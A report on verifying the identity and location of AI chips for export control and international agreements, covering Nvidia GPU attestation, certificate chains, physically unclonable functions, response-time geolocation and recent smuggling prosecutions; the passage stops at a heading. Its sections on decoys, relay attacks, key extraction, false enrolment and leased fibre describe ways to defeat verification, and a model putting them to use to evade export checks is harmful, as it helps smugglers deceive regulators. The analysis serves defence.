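# Cryptographic keys and physical evidence for verifying the identity and location of AI chips

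## What has to be verified about an AI chip, and against whom?

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre, built to train or run large AI models. Only a few companies make the most capable ones, and the United States restricts where those companies may sell them. Neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has gone abroad, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

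Verifying a chip means getting evidence of which chip it is and where it is, without taking the holder's word for it. The verifier may be a regulator, the manufacturer or a treaty partner. It can use a secret number inside the chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity over a network. Or it can rely on physical evidence: tiny manufacturing differences between chips, enclosures that show when someone has opened them, inspections, and sensors outside the chip.

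Suppose the US government has licensed a chip for a data centre in Malaysia. Most Malaysian buyers have needed such a licence only since 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added the requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion and exempted buyers that have their headquarters in the US or a parent company that does.

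Once a day, a landmark (a server at a known location) sends the chip a message. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the same Malaysian example to explain this check in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If the buyer then takes the chip out of its rack, sends it to China, and leaves a small computer on the same network connection, that computer answers the next message.

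Whether the verifier notices depends on what that computer can send. If someone has copied the chip's secret onto it, its answer will be indistinguishable from the real chip's. If it forwards the message to the real chip in China and passes back the reply, the answer will be genuine but late. If the verifier asks only for a serial number, any device with the right number will pass.

### Evidence that diversion happens

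Serial numbers were the weak point in the best-documented diversion case. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, posed as their end user and shipped large numbers of them to China in unmarked boxes. It allegedly sent at least $510 million worth there in a few weeks of spring 2025.

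Prosecutors say the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before the Commerce Department inspected the servers that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on replicas, while surveillance cameras filmed them. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

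Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, published by The Indian Express and AsiaOne (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is at large, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

In another case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas, reported that the US attorney called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to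 export AI chips to China, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

Several more cases remain charges only:

- The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the indictment of Greg Lui, whose servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, a route that Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* describes.
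- In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, prosecutors accuse three people of naming Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China.
- Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China, EconoTimes reports.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is weaker evidence still, because it rests on suspicion without a charge. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and made an on-site check with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that investigators have not publicly established that Megaspeed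 diverted anything, and that the company denies it.

The guilty pleas are evidence that AI chips have been diverted. Before those pleas, in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as quoted by Transformer. Court cases can't establish the total amount diverted because they cover only the people who were caught. Journalists at the Financial Times estimated that $1 billion of Nvidia chips were diverted in three months, a figure that Transformer repeats.

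The offence in the US cases is exporting without a licence, since the US does not ban exports to China outright. Exporters can apply for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications for certain semiconductors.

### Identity, location and integrity

A verifier who wants to catch such schemes has to test three claims: that the chip is the registered one (identity), that it is at the stated place (location), and that nobody has altered it (integrity).

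One claim about a chip can easily be true while another is false. In the Super Micro case, the auditors had the right warehouse, but the machines in it were replicas. If a chip in Shenzhen responds through a device in Malaysia, its identity is correct but its apparent location is false. A chip can also be in the right rack under the right number after someone has opened it and read out its secret. Its responses then prove much less, because a second device could be producing them.

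A location claim that is true when checked can also become false later. CNAS describes a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed the chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An inspector's visit or a single response over the network shows only where the chips were that day, so how often the verifier repeats the check matters as much as how good the check is.

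### Keys, challenges and fingerprints

A sticker is poor evidence of a chip's identity because anyone can read and copy it. Cryptography lets a chip prove that it has a secret identifier without revealing it. The manufacturer fixes a secret number, the private key, in each chip and records a matching number, the public key, which anyone may see. The chip uses the private key and any given message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but working out the private key from the public key would take more computation than any known attacker could perform.

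A signature alone could be an old one that somebody saved, so the verifier sends a challenge, a fresh and unpredictable number *c*. The chip returns *s* = Sign(private key, *c*), and the verifier accepts if Check(public key, *c*, *s*) succeeds. A saved signature fails this check because it was made for an earlier challenge. If the signed message also covers the device's state, such as which version of its built-in software is running, the result is called an attestation.

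A successful check shows only that something with access to the private key produced an answer after the verifier chose the challenge. To conclude that a particular chip answered, the verifier has to assume that the key has never left that chip.

Physical evidence comes from the chip itself. No factory makes two chips exactly alike, and the small differences can be measured, for instance in how fast particular circuits switch. A physical fingerprint is a measurement of these differences that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or measurement whose response depends on this uncontrollable variation. Despite the name, a particular PUF may be possible to clone.

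Keys and fingerprints both need enrolment, which means that somebody must record the chip's public key (usually in a signed certificate) or its fingerprint before the sale, so that the verifier can check against it later. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. Nobody will send a challenge to a chip that is missing from the registry, so that chip can't fail a check.

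Cryptographic and physical evidence often depend on each other. A private key is stored in a physical object, as a pattern of blown fuses or charges in memory cells, and somebody with good enough instruments may be able to read it. Trusting a signature therefore requires trusting the silicon and packaging around the key. Unless an inspector measures the chip in person, the verifier receives its physical fingerprint as numbers over a network and needs some reason, often a signature, to believe that the numbers came from the chip just now. Some designs combine the two kinds of evidence by deriving the key from a physical unclonable function (PUF).

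### Two purposes

In export control, one state checks private buyers. The state has the manufacturer within its jurisdiction, can prosecute, and can refuse the next sale, but enforcement is currently expensive and slow. CNAS notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars in hours or days, while investigators can take years to expose it. A check that caught most diverted chips within weeks would reduce the smuggler's advantage, even if a clever opponent could beat it. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme based on response times would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Chip Security Act, which Asianet Newsable reported had passed a House committee, would require location verification.

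An international agreement on AI would need a higher standard of verification, because rival states would be checking each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call for methods that work even against states determined to conceal violations, and that keep each side's models, data and code confidential. They focus on large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for several months, so a few dozen missing chips would not matter much. But the verifier must also establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips, which keys cannot show because they provide evidence only about registered chips.

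Verifiers also differ in how far they can trust the hardware. A US regulator checking a reseller can assume that Nvidia put the right key in the chip. A Chinese inspector cannot, nor can an American inspecting Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues judge that mechanisms inside chips, and monitoring devices attached to them, will probably remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. This is a serious objection to basing a treaty on today's chips, but a much weaker objection to using them to catch shell companies.

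### Four adversaries

What separates the adversaries below is what they can do to a chip. How much money passes through their hands is a poor guide.

One adversary is a reseller without a laboratory, which buys chips, changes the labels and paperwork, and ships them on. Hao Global is a reasonable example. KEDT reported that the US attorney described it as a shell company with virtually no assets, although more than $50 million in wire transfers linked to China funded the scheme. Such a reseller's equipment is probably about as basic as a hair dryer. It can defeat stickers, invoices and a scheduled inspection, but it can't extract a key from a chip on its own.

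The data-centre operator with physical access and modest equipment runs the chips in its own building and controls the network, the power and the software on the host computers. Its technicians can open a server and probe the circuit board with ordinary electronics tools, and they have time for repeated attempts. The operator can also delay, reroute or block any message to or from the chip.

A state with a chip-analysis laboratory can open the package, strip the chip layer by layer, and image its circuits under an electron microscope. It can also destroy many chips to learn how to read one. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who physically possesses the hardware.

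The manufacturer, or the government with power over it, could compromise a chip without breaking into it, because the manufacturer designs the chip, installs the keys and writes the enrolment records. It could keep copies of the keys or leave a hidden way in. This adversary is hardly a concern for a US export regulator, but it may be the main one for a rival state. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities have raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia responded that they contain no kill switches or back doors. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification built into chips.

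Adversaries can also help one another. According to the Department of Justice, an FBI official said that Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. If that is right, a small trading company was supplying a buyer with a state's resources. Verifiers enforcing export controls therefore can't assume they face only the weakest opponent. Timing helps them somewhat, because a laboratory in China can start work on a chip only after it has left Malaysia, and in the meantime somebody has to explain why it isn't answering the verifier.

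### Five ways to cheat

A decoy is a device left at the approved site to answer for a chip that has moved. The dummy servers were crude decoys that could fool a person counting servers. A decoy needs the chip's private key, or some other way to produce the chip's signatures, to pass a cryptographic challenge, and it must reproduce the chip's measurement to pass a fingerprint check. Timing tests can't expose a decoy that succeeds, because it is at the approved site.

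In a relay attack, equipment at the approved site forwards each challenge to the real chip elsewhere and returns its answer. The signature is genuine and the key never leaves the chip, so identity and integrity both hold and only the location is false. The relay's weakness is the delay added by the extra journey. A data-centre operator, or a reseller who hired someone competent, could set one up with ordinary networking equipment.

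An operator needs no technical skill to stop a chip from responding. It can then blame a fault, a network failure or a fire, or it can disappear, as Grunewald told Transformer the shell companies in smuggling chains do. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and 3 in 100 normally fail in a year. Its operator could report 300 dead chips and sell half of them, and its failure rate would look normal. The verifier therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what a missing response means, and perhaps a right to collect the dead chips. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate can count as presumptive evidence of a violation. That rule suits a treaty between governments, which will still exist next year, but it does little against a company that has dissolved, although the regulator may learn whose orders to refuse in future.

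Physical alteration means opening the chip, its package or its board to read the key, disable a protection, or replace a part. It makes the integrity claim false and is usually a step toward another form of cheating, as when a laboratory extracts a chip's key to build a convincing decoy. Alteration normally leaves traces, but the verifier benefits only if someone later inspects the chip or the chip was built to destroy its key when opened.

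False enrolment corrupts the record before any checking begins. A manufacturer might register a key and keep a copy, enter a different chip's fingerprint, or leave a batch of chips out of the registry. A bribed employee could do some of this without the company's knowledge. The Super Micro charges show why the supply side needs watching too, although they concern servers and sales records rather than chip keys. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the manufacturer helped prepare false documents to get the orders past his own company's approval. Repeating the check does not reveal false enrolment, because a key copied at the factory produces signatures as valid as the original's.

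## How does a chip prove its identity with a key?

Nvidia puts a unique private key, called the device identity key, into each H100, one of its data-centre GPUs, during manufacturing. The key is stored in fuses, tiny links in the silicon that can be set once and never reset.

Nvidia built the system around this key for its customers. A company that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre may not want the building's owner to see its data, so Nvidia offers confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolate and encrypt a workload. Before sending anything secret, the customer needs proof that a genuine, unaltered Nvidia GPU will receive it. An export regulator could use the same proof to check a chip in Malaysia.

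Nvidia has published only overviews, patents and part of the source code for the H100's system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how the system works, partly by inference. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver (the software through which a computer controls its GPU) to observe its exchanges with the chip, recorded the certificates and reports the chip returned, and compared their findings with the patents.

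### Two keys and five certificates

The GPU uses its device identity key to certify a second key, the attestation key, and signs its replies with that one. The attestation key depends on the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs before anything else. When the GPU starts, code in permanent memory begins a sequence in which each piece of firmware loads only if it has a valid signature from Nvidia. The GPU then measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file. It mixes this measurement with its fused secret:

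attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurement)

A GPU running different firmware therefore gets a different attestation key. Suppose Nvidia finds a flaw in version 1 of the firmware and issues version 2. A GPU might still load version 1 because it has a genuine Nvidia signature, but that GPU would not get the attestation key for version 2. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) explains that a device needs to prove its identity and its integrity together, because evidence of intact software is of little use if a compromised device can pass itself off as an intact one.

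A verifier has no reason to trust a public key that simply arrives over the network. Each key needs a certificate, which is a signed statement of whose key it is. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five:

1. Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself.
2. A certificate for the GPU model.
3. A certificate for the provisioner, the Nvidia authority that certifies individual chips.
4. The device identity certificate, which the provisioner signs for one chip.
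5. The attestation certificate, which the GPU signs with its device identity key.

The verifier needs to know only the root certificate in advance. The GPU supplies the device identity and attestation certificates, and the driver supplies the rest of the chain. But the driver runs on the operator's computer, and a dishonest operator could alter it to supply a consistent chain that starts from a root the operator created. The verifier therefore discards the root it receives and uses its own copy of Nvidia's root instead.

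### One challenge and its reply

Say a regulator wants to check an H100 in the Malaysian data centre. It picks a random challenge *c* of 32 bytes, the length that Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* requires, and sends it to the server that houses the GPU. The GPU puts together a report *R*, which contains the challenge, the versions of the driver and firmware, and 64 records, each with the hash of some component or setting. It signs the report with its attestation key:

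*R* = (*c*, versions, *m*₁, …, *m*₆₄)

*s* = Sign(attestation key, *R*)

The server returns *R*, *s* and the certificates, and the regulator makes six checks.

| Check | Forgery it stops |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead back to the verifier's own copy of Nvidia's root | A home-made device with a home-made key |
| Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates | A device using a key that Nvidia already knows is compromised |
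| The signature *s* fits *R* and the attestation certificate | A genuine report that somebody has edited |
| *R* contains the challenge *c* | An old report that somebody saved and sent again |
| The firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report | A report from one version of the firmware presented with the certificate for another |
| The measurements match Nvidia's reference values | A genuine GPU with altered or unsupported software |

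An operator could pass the fourth check with a saved report only if the regulator picked the same challenge twice. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible challenges, so this won't happen if the regulator picks them at random.

For the last check, the regulator needs to know the expected measurements. Nvidia publishes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, which anyone can download using instructions on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. The driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card, have separate manifests. The verifier reads the versions from the report, fetches the matching manifests, checks their signatures, and compares the measurements one by one, failing the GPU if any of them don't match.

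Gu and colleagues studied a verifier that ran inside the customer's own protected virtual machine. Nvidia also offers to do the checking itself, through its Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, the service has covered the H100 since July 2023 and the newer Blackwell GPUs since January 2025. The service returns a signed verdict. Its contents, listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, include an overall pass or fail, the results of the individual checks, the challenge, a device identifier, and whether the device's debugging features are on.

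A signed verdict would be convenient for a regulator. The operator's software could send the report to Nvidia and relay the verdict, but the operator couldn't change it. The regulator would only have to choose the challenge, check that the verdict contains it, and verify Nvidia's signature.

Verifying an Nvidia GPU without Nvidia's involvement is hard. Intel has its own attestation service, but for an Nvidia GPU it forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and returns an error if that service is down. A site without an internet connection can keep local copies of the revocation data and Nvidia's reference values, as Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes, but it needs an agreement with Nvidia to do so.

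### Which part of the chip holds the key?

The H100 has several small security processors, including the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2), and accounts of their duties conflict. Gu and colleagues conclude, largely from Nvidia's patents, that only SEC2 can read the device identity key and that SEC2 produces the attestation report. But in a 2023 talk at GTC, Nvidia's conference, the speakers said the FSP handles attestation. The device identity certificate corresponds to the permanent start-up code of a third processor, the GSP.

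Sources also differ on where trust begins. Linux kernel documentation calls the FSP the hardware root of trust (the component on which every later check depends) for both Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation. But Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia engineer who says that on boards with a separate controller chip, that chip comes before the FSP. They suspect that Nvidia has been moving functions from one processor to another between generations.

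In their view it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 does the attesting, since both are inside the part of the chip that the user has to trust anyway. That seems right for a cloud customer. A verifier who wants to judge how hard the key is to steal has more reason to care, because a flaw in one processor's firmware matters much more if that processor can read the key. (Gu and colleagues leave out attackers who open the chip's package.)

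Nobody outside Nvidia can see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 during start-up, either. When a user asked how SEC2 works on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *About CE and SEC2*, the reply was that Nvidia doesn't document it further. Gu and colleagues also scanned the addresses through which a host computer reads the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads still returned a value. The researchers could not tell what most of those registers do, and they want Nvidia to explain why it leaves them readable.

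Nvidia publishes more detail about some other products. For example, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies which firmware hashes go into which certificate for the BlueField-3 network processor.

### What a valid signature shows

If all six checks pass, the regulator knows that something with access to the attestation key answered this challenge, and that the key's certificate leads back to a device identity key that Nvidia certified. As with any signature, the regulator still has to assume that the device identity key never left the chip.

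The measurements depend on the same assumption. Someone with a copy of the device identity key could generate an attestation key on a laptop and sign a certificate for it. They could then sign a report containing the expected measurements, copied from Nvidia's public manifests, without running a GPU. A thief with only the attestation key could do less, because that key's certificate is tied to particular firmware. The stolen key would become useless once the verifier required a newer version.

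A valid signature does not show where the key is or that only one copy exists. No result in Nvidia's list covers the GPU's location or the number of devices that have used the key.

### Revoking a key and noticing a copy

When Nvidia learns that a key is compromised, it can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers check certificates through an online service, which returns a status of good, revoked or unknown, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*. The sample answer in the documentation is valid for one day, so a verifier that reused such an answer could accept a stolen key for up to a day after Nvidia revoked its certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can include a random number in its query and check that the answer contains the same number.

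Revoking a key makes a decoy useless, but it also disqualifies the real chip, because the two have the same key and the verifier can't tell them apart. If someone stole an honest owner's key, the owner would lose the use of a working GPU wherever attestation is required. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide recommends that users with a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Revocation wouldn't stop a smuggled chip from computing in China, since it only makes verifiers reject the chip's signatures.

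Nvidia could also revoke a certificate higher up the chain, and verifiers would then reject every chip below it. If a flaw exposed the keys of a whole GPU model, Nvidia would have to choose between rejecting thousands of genuine chips and accepting possible fakes that use the exposed keys.

Someone has to notice that a key has been copied before anyone can revoke it. The easiest sign to look for is the same device identifier in two places. If a smuggler extracted one key and loaded it onto ten decoys, a regulator that logged every check would see the same identifier in ten racks and know on the first day that something was wrong.

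A more careful smuggler would extract a separate key for each decoy. The decoy in Malaysia would then answer every challenge while the real chip in China never contacted the regulator, so the log would show one chip with one key. The regulator might still learn of the copy if the real chip's new owner used Nvidia's attestation service, perhaps to reassure a customer, and Nvidia compared its records with the regulator's. A counter inside the chip that went up with every signature would help in such cases, because two devices with the same key would soon have different counts. The counter would not help if the real chip never contacted Nvidia or the regulator.

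A copy made at the factory is even harder to notice, but the verifier can respond by enrolling the chip again after delivery. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has drafted a specification that would let owners issue their own identity certificates for devices on arrival. Staff from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom contributed to the draft, which still has several unwritten sections. The owner has to trust the manufacturer's certificates at enrolment, but the owner's certificates remain valid if somebody later steals the manufacturer's signing keys.

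A new certificate doesn't help if someone already has a copy of the secret from which the device derives its key. In Caliptra, a root-of-trust design that the draft uses as an example, the owner can address this by burning random data into the device after delivery. The device then derives a new key from both the original secret and the random data. A thief who read the original secret in the supply chain can't compute the new key without the random data.

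For export control or a treaty, the regulator or inspector would have to burn in the data instead of the owner. An operator that burned in the data could keep a copy and work with the manufacturer to recreate the key.

### Keys made from physical variation

A secret stored in fuses remains there even when the chip is powered off, so a laboratory can take as long as it likes to look for it. A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead regenerates the secret each time it needs it.

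A common design uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell has two halves that are meant to be identical but always differ slightly. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which half is stronger. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip.

Some cells vary between readings, though, and a single wrong bit would produce an entirely different key. The chip therefore stores helper data at enrolment, which it uses to correct errors. Suppose a group of five cells comes up as 01101. The chip picks a random bit, say 1, and repeats it five times to get 11111. It then compares the two patterns and stores a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 10010 as the helper data.

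The next time the chip starts, one cell is wrong, so the pattern is 01001. The chip compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of those digits are 1, so it decodes the random bit as 1. Comparing 11111 with the helper data then recovers the original pattern, 01101. The method tolerates up to two wrong cells in each group of five. The chip repeats it for many groups and hashes all the recovered patterns into a key.

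In the example, someone who reads the helper data, 10010, can narrow the 32 possible cell patterns to two, 01101 and its opposite. Each group of five cells therefore contributes one secret bit, and a 256-bit key would need 1,280 cells. If the cells tend to come up as 0, an attacker can guess which of the two patterns is more likely, so the designer needs more cells or a better code.

A PUF can also protect a private key chosen by the manufacturer. The chip encrypts that key with a key from the PUF and stores only the encrypted version. The manufacturer has seen the private key, however, and could have kept a copy. If the chip instead generates its own key pair from the PUF, only the public key has to leave the chip for the manufacturer to certify.

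Both hybrids give the verifier an ordinary signature, which proves no more than one made with a fused key. The chip also has to hold the finished key in its circuits while it signs, and anyone who captures the key at that moment can use the copy without the PUF. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 stores its secret in fuses.

### Checking millions of chips

Keys suit large fleets because enrolment records are small. The sample certificate in Nvidia's documentation is 635 bytes. At that size, a registry of ten million chips would need about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, and nobody would have to measure the chips to enrol them.

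Two chips will practically never have the same key by chance. Ten million chips make about 5 × 10¹³ pairs. If each private key is a random 384-bit number, the key size in the sample certificate, the chance that any pair matches is around 1 in 10¹⁰². A faulty random number generator at the factory could make matches much more likely.

The checks also take little computing time. One attestation involves roughly half a dozen signatures on the chip's side of the comparison, and an ordinary processor core can check a signature in about a millisecond. One core could therefore check ten million chips in about 17 hours. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for GPU owners, already does daily checks on a commercial scale.

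Operators may face a larger slowdown from confidential computing, which may have to be on for a chip to produce a report. In its troubleshooting guide, Nvidia tells users who can't retrieve a report to make sure that it is. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the same server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, running a trained model was about 1–3% slower in a good configuration and 30–40% slower in a bad one, and training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. They did not measure the slowdown from attestation itself.

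False alarms could turn out to be the main burden of attestation. Nvidia warned customers that some genuine Hopper GPUs were failing attestation after a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers did not accept the new values as legitimate, so customers had to update the driver.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. False alarms would also be a problem for a regulator. If one genuine chip in 10,000 failed the check on a given day, a fleet of ten million would produce 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to work out which of the failures, if any, were caused by smuggling.

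## How is a chip's location worked out from response times?

A signature reveals nothing about where its key is, but a landmark can time the reply, and no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives a time *t* after the landmark sent the challenge, and signals travel at speed *v*, the whole path there and back was at most *v* × *t* long. The chip can be no further away than half of that:

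*r* = ½ × *t* × *v*

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a reply arrives after 1 ms, the signal has covered at most 200 km there and back, so the device that sent the reply is within 100 km. A reply after 10 ms puts the device within 1,000 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth.

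The true distance is nearly always shorter than *r*, because cables take detours, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

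### Overlapping circles

The response time to one landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. Suppose the chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the verifier has landmarks in Penang and Singapore, each about 300 km away in opposite directions. Each landmark receives a reply after 4 ms, so the chip must be within 400 km of both. The two circles overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 530 km long, with Kuala Lumpur near the middle. More landmarks would shrink this region.

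The operator can enlarge any of these circles by delaying the reply. A 20 ms delay adds 2,000 km to the radius. The operator can't make a circle too small to contain the device that replied, because the signal would have to travel faster than the formula allows.

A fast reply is evidence that the device is near the landmark, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 30 ms, the chip could be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, or across the street on a congested line. The verifier should ask the operator to show that the chip is near the approved site, since response times cannot show that a chip is in China.

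Delays can only add time, so the verifier can also send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. Congestion is intermittent, and the verifier needs only one fast reply.

### Brass and Aarne's proposal

Brass and Aarne proposed this method for AI chips in their 2024 report for IAPS, after comparing it with satellite positioning and the methods phone companies use to find a handset. GPS can locate a device to within about 3–100 metres, while response times can locate it only to within about 10–1,000 km.

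GPS is much easier to fool than response times, because the chip would work out and report its own position from radio signals, and the operator controls which signals reach it. Researchers built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. The chip would also need an antenna, and satellite signals are weak inside data centres. With response times, the landmark measures the delay with its own clock, and the chip probably needs no new hardware.

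An export regulator can accept the loss of precision because it only needs to know whether the chip is outside the restricted countries. In the IAPS scheme, a measurement from one landmark is enough to clear a chip if the landmark is further than *r* from the nearest restricted territory.

IAPS illustrates this with real network measurements. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach Osaka one way, which puts the sender within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. Part of North Korea is also within that radius, but IAPS considers such a fast connection from there extremely unlikely. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. That circle includes much of China, so the regulator would have to investigate.

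These results depend on the assumed signal speed. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre, so the only limit that no operator could beat is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, the Tokyo reply gives a radius of 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS experimented with real network times and found that honest chips might fail more than half the time if the test assumed the vacuum speed. It therefore prefers the fibre speed for now, arguing that beating it would take a lot of effort and might not work, because the signal loses time whenever it switches between cable and radio.

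A cheaper trick is to lease dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no other traffic. IAPS estimates that a private line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, and it treats such lines as a serious weakness of the method. How serious the weakness is depends on the time limit the verifier sets. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so at the speed of light in fibre, a signal would take 6.8 ms even over a perfectly straight private cable. A one-way limit of 5 ms would therefore still rule out a chip in Shanghai. But a verifier that knew ordinary traffic from Shanghai takes 24 ms might set the limit at 15 ms, which a chip there could meet over a leased line.

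The same weakness affects methods that estimate the most likely location from past measurements, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as an alternative to drawing circles. These estimates are more precise when nobody is cheating, but in an experiment that IAPS cites, attackers shifted the estimated location by up to 1,000 km just by adding delay, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A verifier that expects cheating is therefore better off with a large circle that is certain to contain the chip than with a small one that probably does.

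Opinions differ on how soon the method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate its effectiveness as high and say it could start within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high, but gives a timescale of two to four years and describes its precision as relatively low.

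### A test on rented GPUs

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to locate rented GPUs from response times. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Their best result was for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world, to time connections to the server that housed the GPU. Of the 169 devices that got a response, one reported a time under 1 ms, which was impossible from its registered position. That position was probably wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the device and used the other 168. The fastest response among these took 0.79 ms, which places the server within 79 km of the device that recorded it.

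The paper concludes that the B200 was within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The circles also ruled out all 11 false locations tested as decoys. The paper doesn't explain how it derived 44 km when the tightest circle was 79 km, so 79 km is the safer number to rely on.

An earlier test, on a machine in Sofia, went less well. The machine itself sent the messages, and only 30 of 48 landmarks answered. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay report that the test ruled out 9 of 11 decoy sites, but their list includes Sofia itself, so it apparently ruled out nine of ten decoys and failed only on Reykjavik. In a third test, on an older V100 GPU, 167 probes placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site. The nearest reliable probe was further away than in the B200 test, and its circle had a radius of 298 km.

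The tests show that the geometry works on the real internet when landmarks are close and nobody is cheating, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with a dishonest operator. The server's ordinary network software sent the fast responses without involving the GPU. Alpay and Alpay also recorded a physical fingerprint of the GPU and combined the two records under one hash, which they argue stops a relay. The hash proves that nobody has edited the records since, but not that the GPU was in the same building as the server when the server responded. An operator could have passed the GPU's part of the work to a chip abroad.

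### Tying the time to the identity

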